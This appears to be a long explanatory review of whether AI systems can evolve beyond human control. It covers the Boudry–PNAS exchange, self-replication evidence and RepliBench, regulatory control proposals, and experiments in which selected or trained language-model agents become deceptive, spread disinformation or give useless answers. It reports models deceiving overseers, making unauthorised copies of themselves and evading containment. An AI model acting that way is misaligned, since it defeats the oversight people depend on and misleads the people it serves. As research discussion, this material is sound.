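A breeder scenario can gradually turn into an ecosystem as people hand over more of the breeder's work. The paper's most advanced example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks one, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the result. The agents also get better at rewriting agents, because rewriting an agent is a coding task.

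Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an essay on the PNAS paper, classes the Darwin Gödel Machine as domestication because people chose its tests, which are SWE-bench (fixing bugs in software) and Polyglot (a set of coding challenges). He is right, but this control is indirect, because people chose the criterion once and software then applied it to each new agent. If somebody replaced the coding score with money earned, and let the agents spend the money on more computers, much the same loop would become an ecosystem. The Darwin Gödel Machine stays in the breeder category largely because of the choice of score and the limits on what the agents may do.

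### Why intelligence is not like milk

People have bred cows for milk for thousands of years without losing control of them. The PNAS paper attributes this to the fact that milk yield has no bearing on whether people can control a cow's reproduction. AI developers, by contrast, select for cognitive ability, the advantage that let people control other animals. The researchers expect this selection to make AI systems both more able and more likely to deceive people and escape, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

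Boudry replies that people have spent decades selecting chess computers for ability, and that the programs now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control. He argues that a desire to dominate does not come automatically with ability. In his view, somebody has to program it, or it has to evolve over thousands of generations of blind selection.

The chess example shows that ability does not always weaken control. But a chess program deals only with positions on a board, so it learns nothing that would help it copy itself. Developers now select systems for writing software and carrying out long tasks on computers, and a system would need those skills to spread without permission. Selection for useful work can therefore make systems more able to escape, even if it makes them no more inclined to try.

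Developers can also select for docility, as dairy farmers can breed for temperament as well as yield. To take invented numbers, suppose that each generation's gain in ability lowers controllability by 2 points and that direct selection for docility raises it by 3, for a net rise of 1 point. If competition leads developers to put half as much effort into docility, and the gain of 3 drops to 1.5, controllability instead falls by half a point per generation. Real measurements would settle much of the dispute, because the two sides disagree about how closely ability and controllability are linked and how hard developers will keep selecting for docility.

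### Simple parasites and clever hosts

An organism can manipulate a host cleverer than itself. The rabies virus has no brain, yet it changes the behaviour of infected mammals in ways that help it spread. The PNAS paper infers that AI could exploit people long before it matched human intelligence. It therefore suggests that the point at which AI can evolve greater complexity on its own may matter more than the arrival of human-level AI. It adds that current language models can already exploit known human weaknesses, such as our desire for affection and attention.

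Rabies evolved its effect over a long history in which only spreading mattered. The comparison is therefore good evidence about what an ecosystem could produce, but weaker evidence about systems that people select for useful work. Selection for engagement lies between the two. A company that keeps whichever chatbot holds its users longest is technically a breeder, but users' weaknesses determine which version it keeps. The chatbots could become manipulative even if nobody at the company asked for that.

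The authors suggest that people may not have been fully in charge even of ordinary breeding. They ask whether growers who bred cannabis for more THC, its main intoxicating compound, were controlling the plant or being controlled by it. Boudry finds such talk empty, because one could equally say that poodle genes manipulate us into finding poodles cute. He compares engagement-seeking AI to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive. The harm is real, he argues, but it comes from people pursuing profit. That distinction may not matter to a user who cannot put the phone down, but it affects the remedy, because a government can fine or ban a company that breeds AI to be addictive.

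### The exchange in PNAS

The disagreement began when the PNAS paper criticised Boudry and Friederich. Boudry responded with a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*, which he explains in *What Does AI Want?* is a condensed version of his essay. The journal published the authors' reply on 2 July 2026.

One criticism was that domestication assumes central control. Once developers publish a model's weights, the model is easy to copy and alter, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. The critics write that this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that domestication doesn't require central control, since medieval farmers developed their crops through many separate and often unconscious choices. He adds that because people want different things, the systems should develop in many directions, as dogs did, and are less likely to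 converge on one selfish type.

His answer addresses convergence better than loss of control. If ten thousand people each control their own copy of a model, nobody can withdraw the model from all of them. Variety doesn't help much either if one dangerous variant is enough to cause great harm.

The authors had also warned that selection continues after a system leaves its developer. A company may select for docility, but platforms may then favour versions that go viral or evade content filters, and attackers may favour those that attack well. Boudry accepts this and again attributes the harm to human intentions. Police can arrest a criminal who breeds malicious agents, but a feral line of agents has no human breeder to arrest.

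The paper said that current models already deceive people and can carry hidden triggers that survive ordinary safety measures. Boudry thinks most of this is storytelling, because models learn from human writing and, when given a scenario about a rogue AI, produce the text that such a story calls for. He adds that developers retrain models that deceive, which makes deception a disadvantage.

Müller and colleagues reply that it does not matter whether deception arose through evolution or training. A system that can deceive people has leverage over them, and could use it to gain further abilities, including the ability to copy itself with variation. On this view, deception could start uncontrolled evolution rather than result from it. Boudry's point about retraining only partly answers this argument, since companies can only retrain away the deception they detect. Müller and colleagues also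 repeat that breeders can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

The paper had warned of a "Wuhan moment", named after the city of the first known COVID-19 outbreak. Boudry objected that the coronavirus's lineage had been evolving to spread in wild animals for a very long time, whereas AI has been domesticated for its whole history. Müller and colleagues agree, and say that evolvable AI may be only at an early stage. They meant the comparison to show that scientists knew before the pandemic how new animal diseases reach people, and that stricter regulation could have restricted those routes. On this reading, the comparison supports early regulation but gives no reason to think that an outbreak is close.

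Their case for acting now rests mainly on the precautionary principle. They quote the 1992 Rio Declaration, which applies the principle only to "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. They go further and say that the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. The Rio wording easily justifies keeping records of which agents can copy themselves. Whether it justifies strict control over all copying depends on what that control would cost.

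### How much copying do people still control?

Companies control the copying of models they keep on their own servers. They decide how many instances to run, which version customers get and when to retire it. An agent may start further instances to help with a task, but only on an account that people can close.

The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, can stop distributing the file but can't delete the copies on other people's machines or the altered versions those people have made. Even so, people normally carry out each step of the copying, because someone has to store the file, provide a computer and pay for the electricity.

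This would change if AI systems could copy themselves. According to The Brighter Side of News, the PNAS paper acknowledged in April that known agents could not fully replicate themselves. In their July reply, Müller and colleagues seem to contradict this, writing that current systems have replicated themselves without explicit prompting and have exploited weaknesses in host computers to make unauthorised copies. They cite one preprint for each claim, from 2025 and 2026, and add that neither result was a product of evolution.

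Both statements can be true, because "self-replication" covers several abilities. A system that makes a working copy of itself during an experiment has shown one of them. To survive outside the experiment, it would also have to find computers to run on, pay for them or take them over, and recover when people shut copies down. Its copies could evolve only if they passed on their differences to their own copies over many generations. The reply reports progress on the first steps, including getting onto a machine without permission, but does not report a population that maintains itself.

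The main official test, RepliBench from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also separates these abilities by breaking replication into component tasks such as acquiring resources and deploying a new instance. The institute published RepliBench in April 2025 and reported that the models it had tested could do many of these tasks but did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own. That assessment predates the 2026 preprint, and Müller and colleagues warn that models' capabilities are improving at an alarming rate.

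People still decide which AI systems get copied. They used to keep that control simply because no AI system could copy itself. As systems acquire the separate skills needed to do so, human control depends more on access rules, computer security and people's willingness to keep certain experiments in the laboratory. The PNAS paper likewise describes open-ended evolution in AI as limited for now by deployment policy, which can change quickly.

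### If copying escaped

Boudry and the PNAS paper disagree about how close uncontrolled copying is and how bad it would be. Boudry thinks that current techniques are not bringing us to the verge of it, while the PNAS paper calls for immediate regulation. But Boudry also thinks it plausible that some AI systems are bound to go feral eventually, by accident or through malice, so the disagreement about timing is narrower than it appears in the letters.

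They differ more about the consequences. The PNAS paper predicts that an efficient self-copier will sooner or later divert resources people need to survive, because AI systems and people draw on the same ones. In the press release, Szathmáry warns that evolvable AI could replace or at least dominate humans. The paper cites cyanobacteria as a precedent. Without intending to, these microbes filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the planet hostile to earlier life.

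Boudry expects an arms race between feral AI systems and defenders that neither side wins for good, as has happened with computer viruses for decades. Some viruses alter their own code to avoid detection, but defenders still catch up long before every computer is infected. He also notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, and he expects well-behaved AI systems to help hunt down the feral ones. He thinks feral AI would become an existential threat only if a rogue system improved itself too fast for anyone to respond.

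Parasites and cyanobacteria point to different outcomes because a parasite that kills off its hosts loses its means of living, while the cyanobacteria did not need the organisms they poisoned. Feral AI would begin much more like a parasite, since it would depend on people to run the power stations and make the chips. Boudry's comparison is reassuring as long as this dependence lasts.

Both sides accept that attempts at eradication would favour whatever evaded them, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The PNAS paper concludes that anything short of complete control will undermine itself, but a small calculation suggests that this is too strong. Suppose that each copy of a feral system would make three more if left alone, and that defenders catch 80% of copies before they can reproduce. Each copy then leaves 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 successors on average, so the line dies out despite the imperfect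 control, after a single escape has produced an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 copies in total.

Containment fails if a variant that is better at evading defenders appears before the original type dies out. A variant that defenders catch only 60% of the time leaves an average of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 successors, so it spreads. If defenders catch 70% of the original type instead of 80%, each escape produces an average of 10 copies, four times as many, and such a variant has four times as many chances to arise. More escapes also mean more chances, while a system that could deliberately redesign itself would need fewer. Early and thorough containment is therefore very useful even when it is imperfect, but weak containment could be worse than its catch rate suggests.

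### Who would control the breeders?

The PNAS paper calls for human approval of any attempt by an AI system to deploy or host itself. It also proposes treating altered versions of a model as genetic material, with records of where each change came from and a review before anyone combines them. Its other proposals include licences, staged releases, audits, and routine tests that penalise deception. Above all, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the reproduction of AI systems must remain under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete".

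*Robot Evolution*, a paper on the ethics of evolving physical robots that predates the PNAS paper, proposes confining their reproduction to one or a few centres with a kill switch. Central control makes sense for robots because they need a factory to build their offspring, whereas software needs only a computer with enough memory. Data centres are the closest equivalent to a factory, but controlling them would not cover the smaller models that run on ordinary machines.

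*Evolving AI* (2026), a commentary on the website of the NESS, a sceptics' society, questions whether isolating an AI system in a sealed test environment would be enough, since a system prone to deception might trick its users into thinking it is safe to release.

Rana and Singh try to make the proposals precise enough for a regulator to apply. Their "evolvability risk assessment" looks at the whole system around a model and checks for five properties:

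- It can create new copies or instances on its own.
- Changes to its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- Something generates variation, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging.
- Rewards, benchmarks, user engagement, market success or evasion determine which versions survive.
- It can act on the world, for example through a browser, cloud services or robots.

The list describes an evolutionary loop well, but it is a weak filter as it stands, because an ordinary coding assistant that keeps notes between sessions, revises its own instructions, browses the web and competes for customers already has four of the five properties. Rana and Singh's example is Continual Harness, a method for an agent to improve its prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. The agent inherits its earlier changes, but it is a single agent, not a population in which some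 members leave more copies than others. A regulator would have to decide how much of each property is too much, and the letter calls for such thresholds without giving a scale.

Its conditions for release are firmer. Developers would keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and merged models. An agent could not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and each variant would carry a digital signature that its issuer could revoke. Independent logs would record risky actions, and developers would have to specify shutdown tests in advance. A cloud company could enforce much of this by refusing to run unsigned agents. But someone running an open-weight model on their own computer could remove the check, so revocable signatures work best where people already have control.

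Rana and Singh place these duties on developers, and mention regulators and audits without saying who would inspect or what the penalty would be. A national regulator could bind companies in its own country, and large cloud providers could watch for agents that rent computers for themselves. Absolute control would also require governments to end the release of open weights, police the hardware that can run large models, and secure the agreement of every country able to train one. This comes close to the worldwide coordination that Hendrycks called unprecedented.

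Licensing all copying through one authority would also give a few people great power, because they would decide which AI systems everyone else could have. Large companies could absorb the cost of lineage records and audits more easily than a university or a small firm, so the rules might protect the companies they were meant to restrain. Boudry and Friederich list the concentration of power through AI as a threat to democracy, alongside rogue systems. By their definition, a dictator who fully controlled copying would have perfectly domesticated AI, even though the people living under that government would have no control over it.

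Centralisation would also remove some protection against mistakes. A bad choice by one of many breeders affects one group of systems, while the same choice by a single breeder would reach every system in use. The fault would also be harder to notice, because there would be fewer independent systems for comparison.

A narrower rule, banning only AI systems that copy themselves without a person's decision, would avoid much of this. People could still copy, alter and share models, so the ban would not need an authority over every download. Boudry supports the PNAS paper's safeguards against self-replicating AI and thinks governments should probably ban such agents outright. A ban of this kind would do little about the risks of open weights. It would also require somebody to inspect data centres for banned agents, and an inspector with that access could learn a great deal about what everyone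 else was running.

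## What happens when language-model agents are put under selection?

People can control every act of copying and still end up with AI systems that nobody would want. Pilgrim and colleagues showed this in October 2026 with the small simulated markets described earlier. They set the rules for removing an agent, choosing a parent and rewriting its prompt, and could have stopped the experiment at any time. Yet the agents in one of the two markets came to give mostly wrong answers, because that market paid the same for any answer.

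Other experiments report that competition makes language models more deceptive or more cooperative, but some of them do not involve selection. In one of these, researchers trained a model on messages that had won a contest. In another, an agent rewrote its own instructions after seeing whether it had won. The difference affects the remedy, because a company can change how it trains its own model but cannot decide by itself which of its competitors' agents get copied.

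### Two prices, two populations

In each round, all twenty agents received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), with new numbers every time. Each agent began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for each answer it submitted, right or wrong. In one market, the researchers fined an agent 500 units for each wrong answer. In the other, there was no fine, but an agent paid 1 unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) it wrote.

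When an agent went bankrupt, the program randomly picked one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round. Claude rewrote that survivor's prompt, and a new agent started with the rewritten prompt and 1,000 units. Each run lasted 25 rounds, and the researchers ran each market ten times.

The first agents got 37% of their answers right and wrote about 310 tokens per answer. Such an agent would lose an average of 215 units a round in the market with fines and about 210 in the market with a token charge, so its money would last about five rounds in either. To break even, it had to get 80% of its answers right in the first market or write no more than 100 tokens per answer in the second.

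| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens, round 1 | Tokens, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random removal | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The third row comes from a comparison in which the researchers removed two agents at random each round, regardless of performance. Across the two markets, no run with a token charge finished above any run with fines on either measure.

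The evolved prompts are in ordinary English, so anyone can read them. In the market with fines, late prompts included "work through each problem step by step" and "double-check your calculations". In the market with a token charge, they included "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word". Language models do long arithmetic much better when they write out their working, so these agents saved money by leaving out the steps that had made them accurate. They still wrote an average of 160 tokens and lost 60 units a round, which helps to explain why bankruptcies were more common in that market.

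The collapse in accuracy is less surprising given that a wrong answer earned as much as a right one. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that poor agents are less likely to succeed where people check their work, but point out that in some fields people cannot or do not check it. The pressure to write less is realistic, since in most real systems tokens cost money or are limited.

Pilgrim and colleagues compare the silent calculators with the selfish systems that Hendrycks describes, because the calculators took money for useless answers, although no agent was pursuing its own interest. The comparison fits Hendrycks's broad definition, but the experiment is little evidence about whether people can stop a system, since the agents had no way to resist removal. It shows that people can keep full control of copying and still lose a quality they did not pay for.

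### Selection and mutation bias

A population of prompts can also change because of the way the prompts are copied. If Claude tends to add advice such as "work carefully" whenever it rewrites a prompt, accuracy will rise over the rounds even if successful agents leave no more copies than unsuccessful ones. This tendency of the copying process to push a trait in one direction is called mutation bias.

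The Price equation, which Hendrycks uses to argue that AI systems can evolve, separates the two causes:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is an agent's value for some trait, such as accuracy, and w is the number of copies the agent leaves. Their population averages are z̄ and w̄. The average difference in z between an agent and its copies is Δz. The first term is the effect of selection, which is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term is the effect of imperfect copying, including any mutation bias.

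Suppose half the agents have an accuracy of 30% and half 50%, for an average of 40%. The better agents leave 1.5 copies each and the worse ones 0.5. With exact copying, average accuracy rises to 45% in one generation, entirely because of selection. If rewriting also adds 4 points to each copy, the average reaches 49%. If every agent instead leaves one copy and rewriting still adds 4 points, the average rises to 44% without any selection, and an observer who saw only the averages could easily mistake this for adaptation.

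Pilgrim and colleagues estimated the second term by making removal random. They also chose the parents at random in that condition, so the first term was zero apart from luck. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. Taken alone, a rise this consistent across ten runs would occur by chance about 4% of the time if rewriting had no effect. But the researchers ran twelve such tests, which makes a chance finding more likely, and correcting for this raised the figure to about 12%. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so they do not claim a bias, but they say they cannot rule one out. With only ten runs, the result is quite compatible with a large bias.

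The comparison lets them attribute three of the four market changes to selection. The exception is the rise in tokens in the market with fines, where the final average of 443 was not reliably different from the 383 under random removal. Accuracy in the same market rose 57 points, of which simple subtraction attributes 27 to selection. This is probably too low, because that market replaced agents less than half as often as the comparison did, so Claude had fewer chances to rewrite its prompts.

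The evidence for selection is strongest in the market with a token charge. It replaced agents at almost the same rate as the comparison, but its final accuracy was 57 points lower. Any bias in rewriting seems to favour longer and more accurate answers, so selection must have overcome any such bias.

Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, studied rewriting without selection, using programs instead of prompts. They asked language models to alter short programs that steer an agent around a grid. Each chain of alterations ran for 300 steps, and every valid alteration was accepted, whether or not it improved the program. To track changes in structure, they reduced each program to a skeleton that left out details such as which way the agent turned. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the alterations produced a skeleton that had already appeared in the chain.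 A traditional method, which replaces a random part of a program with a randomly generated part, did not get stuck in this way.

Gurkan and colleagues found a bias towards familiar forms, which may be good or bad. This matters for evolution because selection can favour only the variants that copying produces. A language model rarely breaks what it rewrites, but it may keep producing the same few designs. Some loss of diversity in an evolving population could therefore come from the rewriting rather than from competition.

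### An earlier experiment on cooperation

Mutation bias was already a problem in Vallinder and Hughes (2024), *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. They had twelve agents play the Donor Game, in which each agent starts with 10 units and meets a different partner each round. One of the pair, the donor, gives up as much as it chooses, and the other receives twice that amount. All the agents get richer if they all give generously, but each does better in the short run by giving nothing. Donors can see how much their partner gave last time, and a little about how the partner's earlier partner behaved, so they can refuse to help agents that gave little.

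After twelve rounds, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores and wrote their own strategies. The researchers repeated this for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models. On average, cooperation rose in populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not in those of Gemini 1.5 Flash, and it fell slightly in all five runs with GPT-4o.

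Even with Claude, cooperation took off in only three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of its resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population may need some minimum of initial generosity to avoid ending with everyone refusing to give. Five runs are too few to locate such a threshold, but the pattern fits the familiar idea that generosity benefits the giver only if enough others return it.

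This experiment involved selection because poorer agents disappeared and survivors influenced their replacements. In the most successful Claude run, the survivors were more generous than the agents that dropped out in six of the generations, compared with only two in the corresponding GPT-4o run. However, Claude's new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. Mutation bias would produce this pattern. Vallinder and Hughes had no condition without selection, and they say that to test for the bias they would need to compare new agents' strategies against an unchanging population.

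The agents also knew more than those in the simulated markets. They were told in their instructions that the best-performing half would survive, so a new agent could reason about what would work, and any improvement might come from that reasoning rather than from selection. Pilgrim and colleagues withheld the payment rule partly to exclude this possibility.

Vallinder and Hughes also let donors punish recipients by giving up some of their own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude's populations became richer on average, although they used the option in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini's populations used it in 14% of encounters and became much poorer. The same rule had opposite effects on the two models, so a result from a single model may not hold for others. Cooperation among AI agents can also harm people, for example if sellers' agents cooperate to keep prices high.

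### How selection on one trait moves another

The silent calculators became inaccurate because accuracy and token use are correlated. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between an agent's average accuracy and its average token use was 0.82, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. The correlation was 0.78 under random removal, so selection did not create the link, which came from the way Claude does arithmetic.

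Biologists have a standard equation for such cases, which Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold used in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (1983). For two traits, it gives the changes in their averages over one generation:

Δz̄₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Δz̄₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

Each β is a selection gradient, which measures how much an individual's relative fitness changes when one trait increases by a unit and the other stays the same. G₁₁ and G₂₂ are the heritable variances of the two traits, which measure how much individuals differ in ways that their offspring inherit. G₁₂ is the heritable covariance, which measures how much the two traits vary together. Unless G₁₂ is zero, selection on one trait also changes the other, even if the other has no effect on fitness.

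Let trait 1 be token use and trait 2 accuracy in percentage points. To take invented numbers, suppose that the heritable part of token use has a standard deviation of 100, that of accuracy has one of 25, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Then G₁₁ is 100² = 10,000, G₂₂ is 25² = 625, and G₁₂ is 0.8 × 100 × 25 = 2,000. If each extra token reduces relative fitness by 0.002 and accuracy does not matter, the changes in one generation are:

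Token use: 10,000 × (−0.002) = −20 tokens

Accuracy: 2,000 × (−0.002) = −4 points

Now suppose that fitness depends only on accuracy, and each point adds 0.0064. Accuracy rises by 625 × 0.0064 = 4 points, and token use rises by 2,000 × 0.0064 = 12.8. The earlier 4-point fall in accuracy came with a larger change in token use, a drop of 20, because selection always moves its direct target more than the correlated trait, relative to each trait's spread. The markets show the same asymmetry. Where Pilgrim and colleagues charged for tokens, accuracy fell by 27 points and token use by 149. Where they fined errors, accuracy rose by 57 points and token use by only 131. The difference is larger than in the example, partly because accuracy cannot fall below zero and perhaps because of mutation bias.

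If both pressures apply at once, the two effects on accuracy cancel, and token use falls by 20 − 12.8 = 7.2 tokens per generation, a little over a third of the original rate. A correlation between two traits therefore makes it slower to improve one while protecting the other, but only a perfect correlation makes it impossible. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing a market that prices both accuracy and token use.

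Boudry disagrees with Müller's group about how strongly ability correlates with controllability. In these markets, a second pressure could protect accuracy because arithmetic is easy to check, but developers may have no equally reliable way to measure whether people can control a system.

Pilgrim and colleagues chose a harmful correlation that researchers already knew about, so their markets do not show how often such correlations occur. They mention two more surprising examples. Models trained to write insecure code also began to behave badly in unrelated ways, and models that learned from human approval became sycophantic at the expense of accuracy. Both arose in training, so it is still unknown whether selection among agents would reveal similar links.

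The study has other limits. It used one model and one kind of problem, and the researchers adjusted the rewriting instruction, the number of agents and the number of rounds in a pilot. They chose five-digit numbers so that accuracy could rise or fall. The agents never traded, talked or set prices, so they could not collude, but this also left out most of what happens in a market. Pilgrim and colleagues present the work as showing one set of conditions sufficient for AI agents to evolve, and it supports that claim well.

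### Training a model to win over an audience

Selecting agents for winning approval is more realistic than selecting them for correct arithmetic. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when language models learn to win customers, voters and followers. The title refers to an essay about competitions in which everyone sacrifices something valuable to keep up.

El and Zou used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles, with instructions to stay faithful to the source. For each item, the model wrote two versions, and twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what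 the simulated people thought of both versions. GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new items for harmful content.

The clearest result came from Qwen's social media posts under the second method. The trained model beat the original in 57.5% of contests, and the share of its posts that GPT-4o flagged as disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, the 188.6% increase given in the paper's abstract. The disinformation test was narrow, covering only numbers and quantitative claims that were not in the source. In one example, the trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing, but the figure in the article was at least 78.

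The abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. With the method that produced the 14% rise, Llama won 55.9% of contests, and the share of misleading pitches rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. The election figures likewise combine one model's gain in votes with the other's increase in harmful content. Harmful content still increased for nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, and only disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell.

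The results were weaker when El and Zou described the simulated people by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of with short biographies. Misleading sales pitches still increased by an average of 18%, and populist language by 19%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The effects of training a model on approval therefore seem to depend on the audience.

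El and Zou also asked real people which product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. People preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%, so the gain in persuasiveness extended beyond simulated customers. But these people were only comparing descriptions. A customer who buys a case because it is described as silicone, and then finds that it is not, may return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou say that real users might limit the harm by penalising false claims in this way.

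El and Zou's experiment resembles selection because winning messages shaped the next version of the model, but it was training, and no agent left more copies than another. Training a model on its own writing might also make it more careless with facts, whichever messages the audience prefers. The experiment doesn't rule out this training equivalent of mutation bias. El and Zou don't report training a model on randomly chosen messages, which would be the natural comparison.

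Providers can keep some control over what their models are trained to do. OpenAI blocked El and Zou from using its training service to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task, though it allowed the sales and social media tasks. They still trained the two open-weight models to win votes, because that did not require a provider's permission.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

An agent can also change by revising its own instructions after seeing how they worked, without any change to its weights or competition between lineages. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) let agents do this in simulated contests for business contracts. Two bidders received private descriptions of their real abilities, prices and schedules. Typically, one could meet the client's budget but not the deadline, and the other could meet the deadline but not the budget. GPT-4o played the client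 and saw only what the bidders told it, while a separate copy of GPT-4o compared their claims with the truth.

After a bidding session, one bidder reviewed what had happened, including whether it had won, and rewrote its instructions once. The researchers tested six models on 50 contracts. When the instructions did not mention deception, the average win rate rose from 6% to 37% after the rewrite.

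The agents were already lying before they rewrote their instructions. Depending on the model, 84% to 94% of first attempts contained at least one false claim, compared with 90% to 98% afterwards. The average number of false claims per session rose by about a tenth, from 3.3 to 3.7, while wins increased sixfold. The share of turns containing a false claim rose more, from 48% to 63%. The rewritten instructions may have produced more effective lies, as Ying and colleagues believe, but they may also have produced better sales pitches in general.

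The low starting win rate makes the improvement harder to interpret. The client was told to choose one of the two bidders, yet before the rewrite the other bidder also won at most 4% of the time. The two together won at most 12% of contests with any model.

Ying and colleagues also told some agents to use deception and others to compete honestly before the agents rewrote their instructions. They then tested strategies developed for one contract on nine others. Gemini and Qwen won every time when told to deceive, while Qwen won 67% of the time when told to be honest. The researchers conclude that deception transfers better to new situations. But agents that had not rewritten their instructions won only 11% to 22% of these contests, so the honest guidance also helped a great deal. Both groups in this comparison were dishonest, because the honest guidance did not stop agents from making false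 claims. Even with it, Gemini and Kimi made more than five per session, more than agents without guidance did.

The paper calls deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning that once nearly everyone deceives, no rare alternative can displace it. Testing this would require a population of deceivers, a few honest newcomers and many generations in which the more successful strategies spread. In the paper's experiment, one agent rewrote its instructions once, and no strategy spread through a population. The contests also left out reputation, because clients never found out that they had hired a liar. Honest bidders might do much better if clients could find out who had lied and remember it.

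Ying and colleagues did not control for bias in the rewriting. In the condition they call neutral, agents received no advice about honesty but still learned whether they had won. To find out whether winning and losing drove the change, researchers would have to let agents rewrite their instructions without learning the result, or after false reports of it.

### Competing for food or for mates

Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, asked whether the kind of competition matters as well as its strength. The title refers to an idea from psychology that performance is best under moderate stress. Sixteen agents, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, moved around a grid where they could gather food, trade, fight or rest. Each agent used up some food every turn and died if it ran out.

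When agents used 2 units of food per turn, they made 11 trades in one run and 12 in another. They made 29 trades at 5 units and only 8 at 7 units. Pasichnyk concludes that cooperation peaks under moderate pressure. But at 7 units the agents died so quickly that the game lasted 20 turns instead of 60. They made 0.4 trades per turn, twice as many as at 2 units and not far below the peak of 0.48 at 5 units. Trade therefore fell under severe pressure mostly because the game was shorter. Only the 2-unit setting was run more than once, so the peak itself could be due to chance.

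In another version, food was easy to get and the agents competed for mates. Eight could propose reproduction, and the other eight could accept or refuse. There were no attacks, compared with 76 and 85 in the two survival games where food was equally easy to get. Twelve agents were alive at the end, compared with three or four in those games. The agents also sent eight messages, which only this version allowed.

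The contrast in violence is striking, but it rests on one run with a smaller grid and 40 turns instead of 60. If it holds up, it would suggest that rivalry need not make agents aggressive when they need one another's consent to succeed. Even then, it would not be a result of evolution. The survival games are what Godfrey-Smith calls culling, since agents died and none reproduced. The mating game produced only three offspring, which inherited attributes such as strength and speed, while the model making their decisions stayed the same. So little was inherited that no change accumulated for mutation bias to distort, and Pasichnyk ran no control for it. The agents' behaviour came from what Claude had already learned, probably including a great deal of human writing about famine and courtship. Testing whether peaceful strategies would also spread in such a setting would require letting agents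 pass them on over many generations and comparing the results with random removal.

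## Does competition make AI populations more robust?

Whether competition makes a population robust depends on the threat. Opponents can exploit its members, copying errors can erode their abilities, and a change in conditions can harm them all at once. Much of the evidence comes from small self-copying programs in simulated computers. Researchers can follow these programs through many generations, but the programs do no work for anyone, so they provide more evidence about persistence than about task robustness.

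### Errors in copying

In 2001 Claus Wilke, Chris Adami and colleagues found that a slow replicator can beat a fast one if the mutation rate is high enough. They used digital organisms, programs that copy themselves in a simulated computer and compete for its processing time. According to Caltech, where Wilke and Adami worked, the team evolved 40 pairs of populations, each pair from a different ancestor. The two populations in a pair evolved under the same conditions, except that one had four times the other's mutation rate.

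In 12 of the pairs, the main program from the low-mutation population copied itself at least about one and a half times as fast as its counterpart. The researchers made the two programs in each of these pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In all 12, raising the mutation rate switched the advantage to the slower program.

They called this "survival of the flattest". The name comes from picturing evolution as a landscape, where height is the rate of copying and neighbouring points are programs that differ by a mutation. The fast program sits on a high, narrow peak, so most mutations make its offspring copy much more slowly. The slow program sits on a low, broad hill, so its mutated offspring copy nearly as fast as it does. Wilke said that "organisms can trade replication speed for robustness against mutations".

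To take invented numbers, suppose that the fast program makes 3 copies in the time the slow one makes 2. A mutation disables a copy of the fast program 80% of the time, but a copy of the slow program only 30% of the time. If a fraction *u* of all copies carries a mutation, the numbers of working copies are:

Fast: 3 × (1 − 0.8*u*)

Slow: 2 × (1 − 0.3*u*)

When 20% of copies carry a mutation, the fast program leaves 2.52 working copies and the slow one 1.88. When 80% do, the fast program leaves 1.08 and the slow one 1.52. The slow program leaves more working copies once the share passes about 56%.

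In *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms*, Edlund and Adami studied how programs become tolerant in this way. As their digital organisms adapted to a high mutation rate, the average mutation did less damage, and in many cases up to 30% of mutations came to have no effect. Edlund and Adami think this happened because the vital sections of each program became less entangled with one another.

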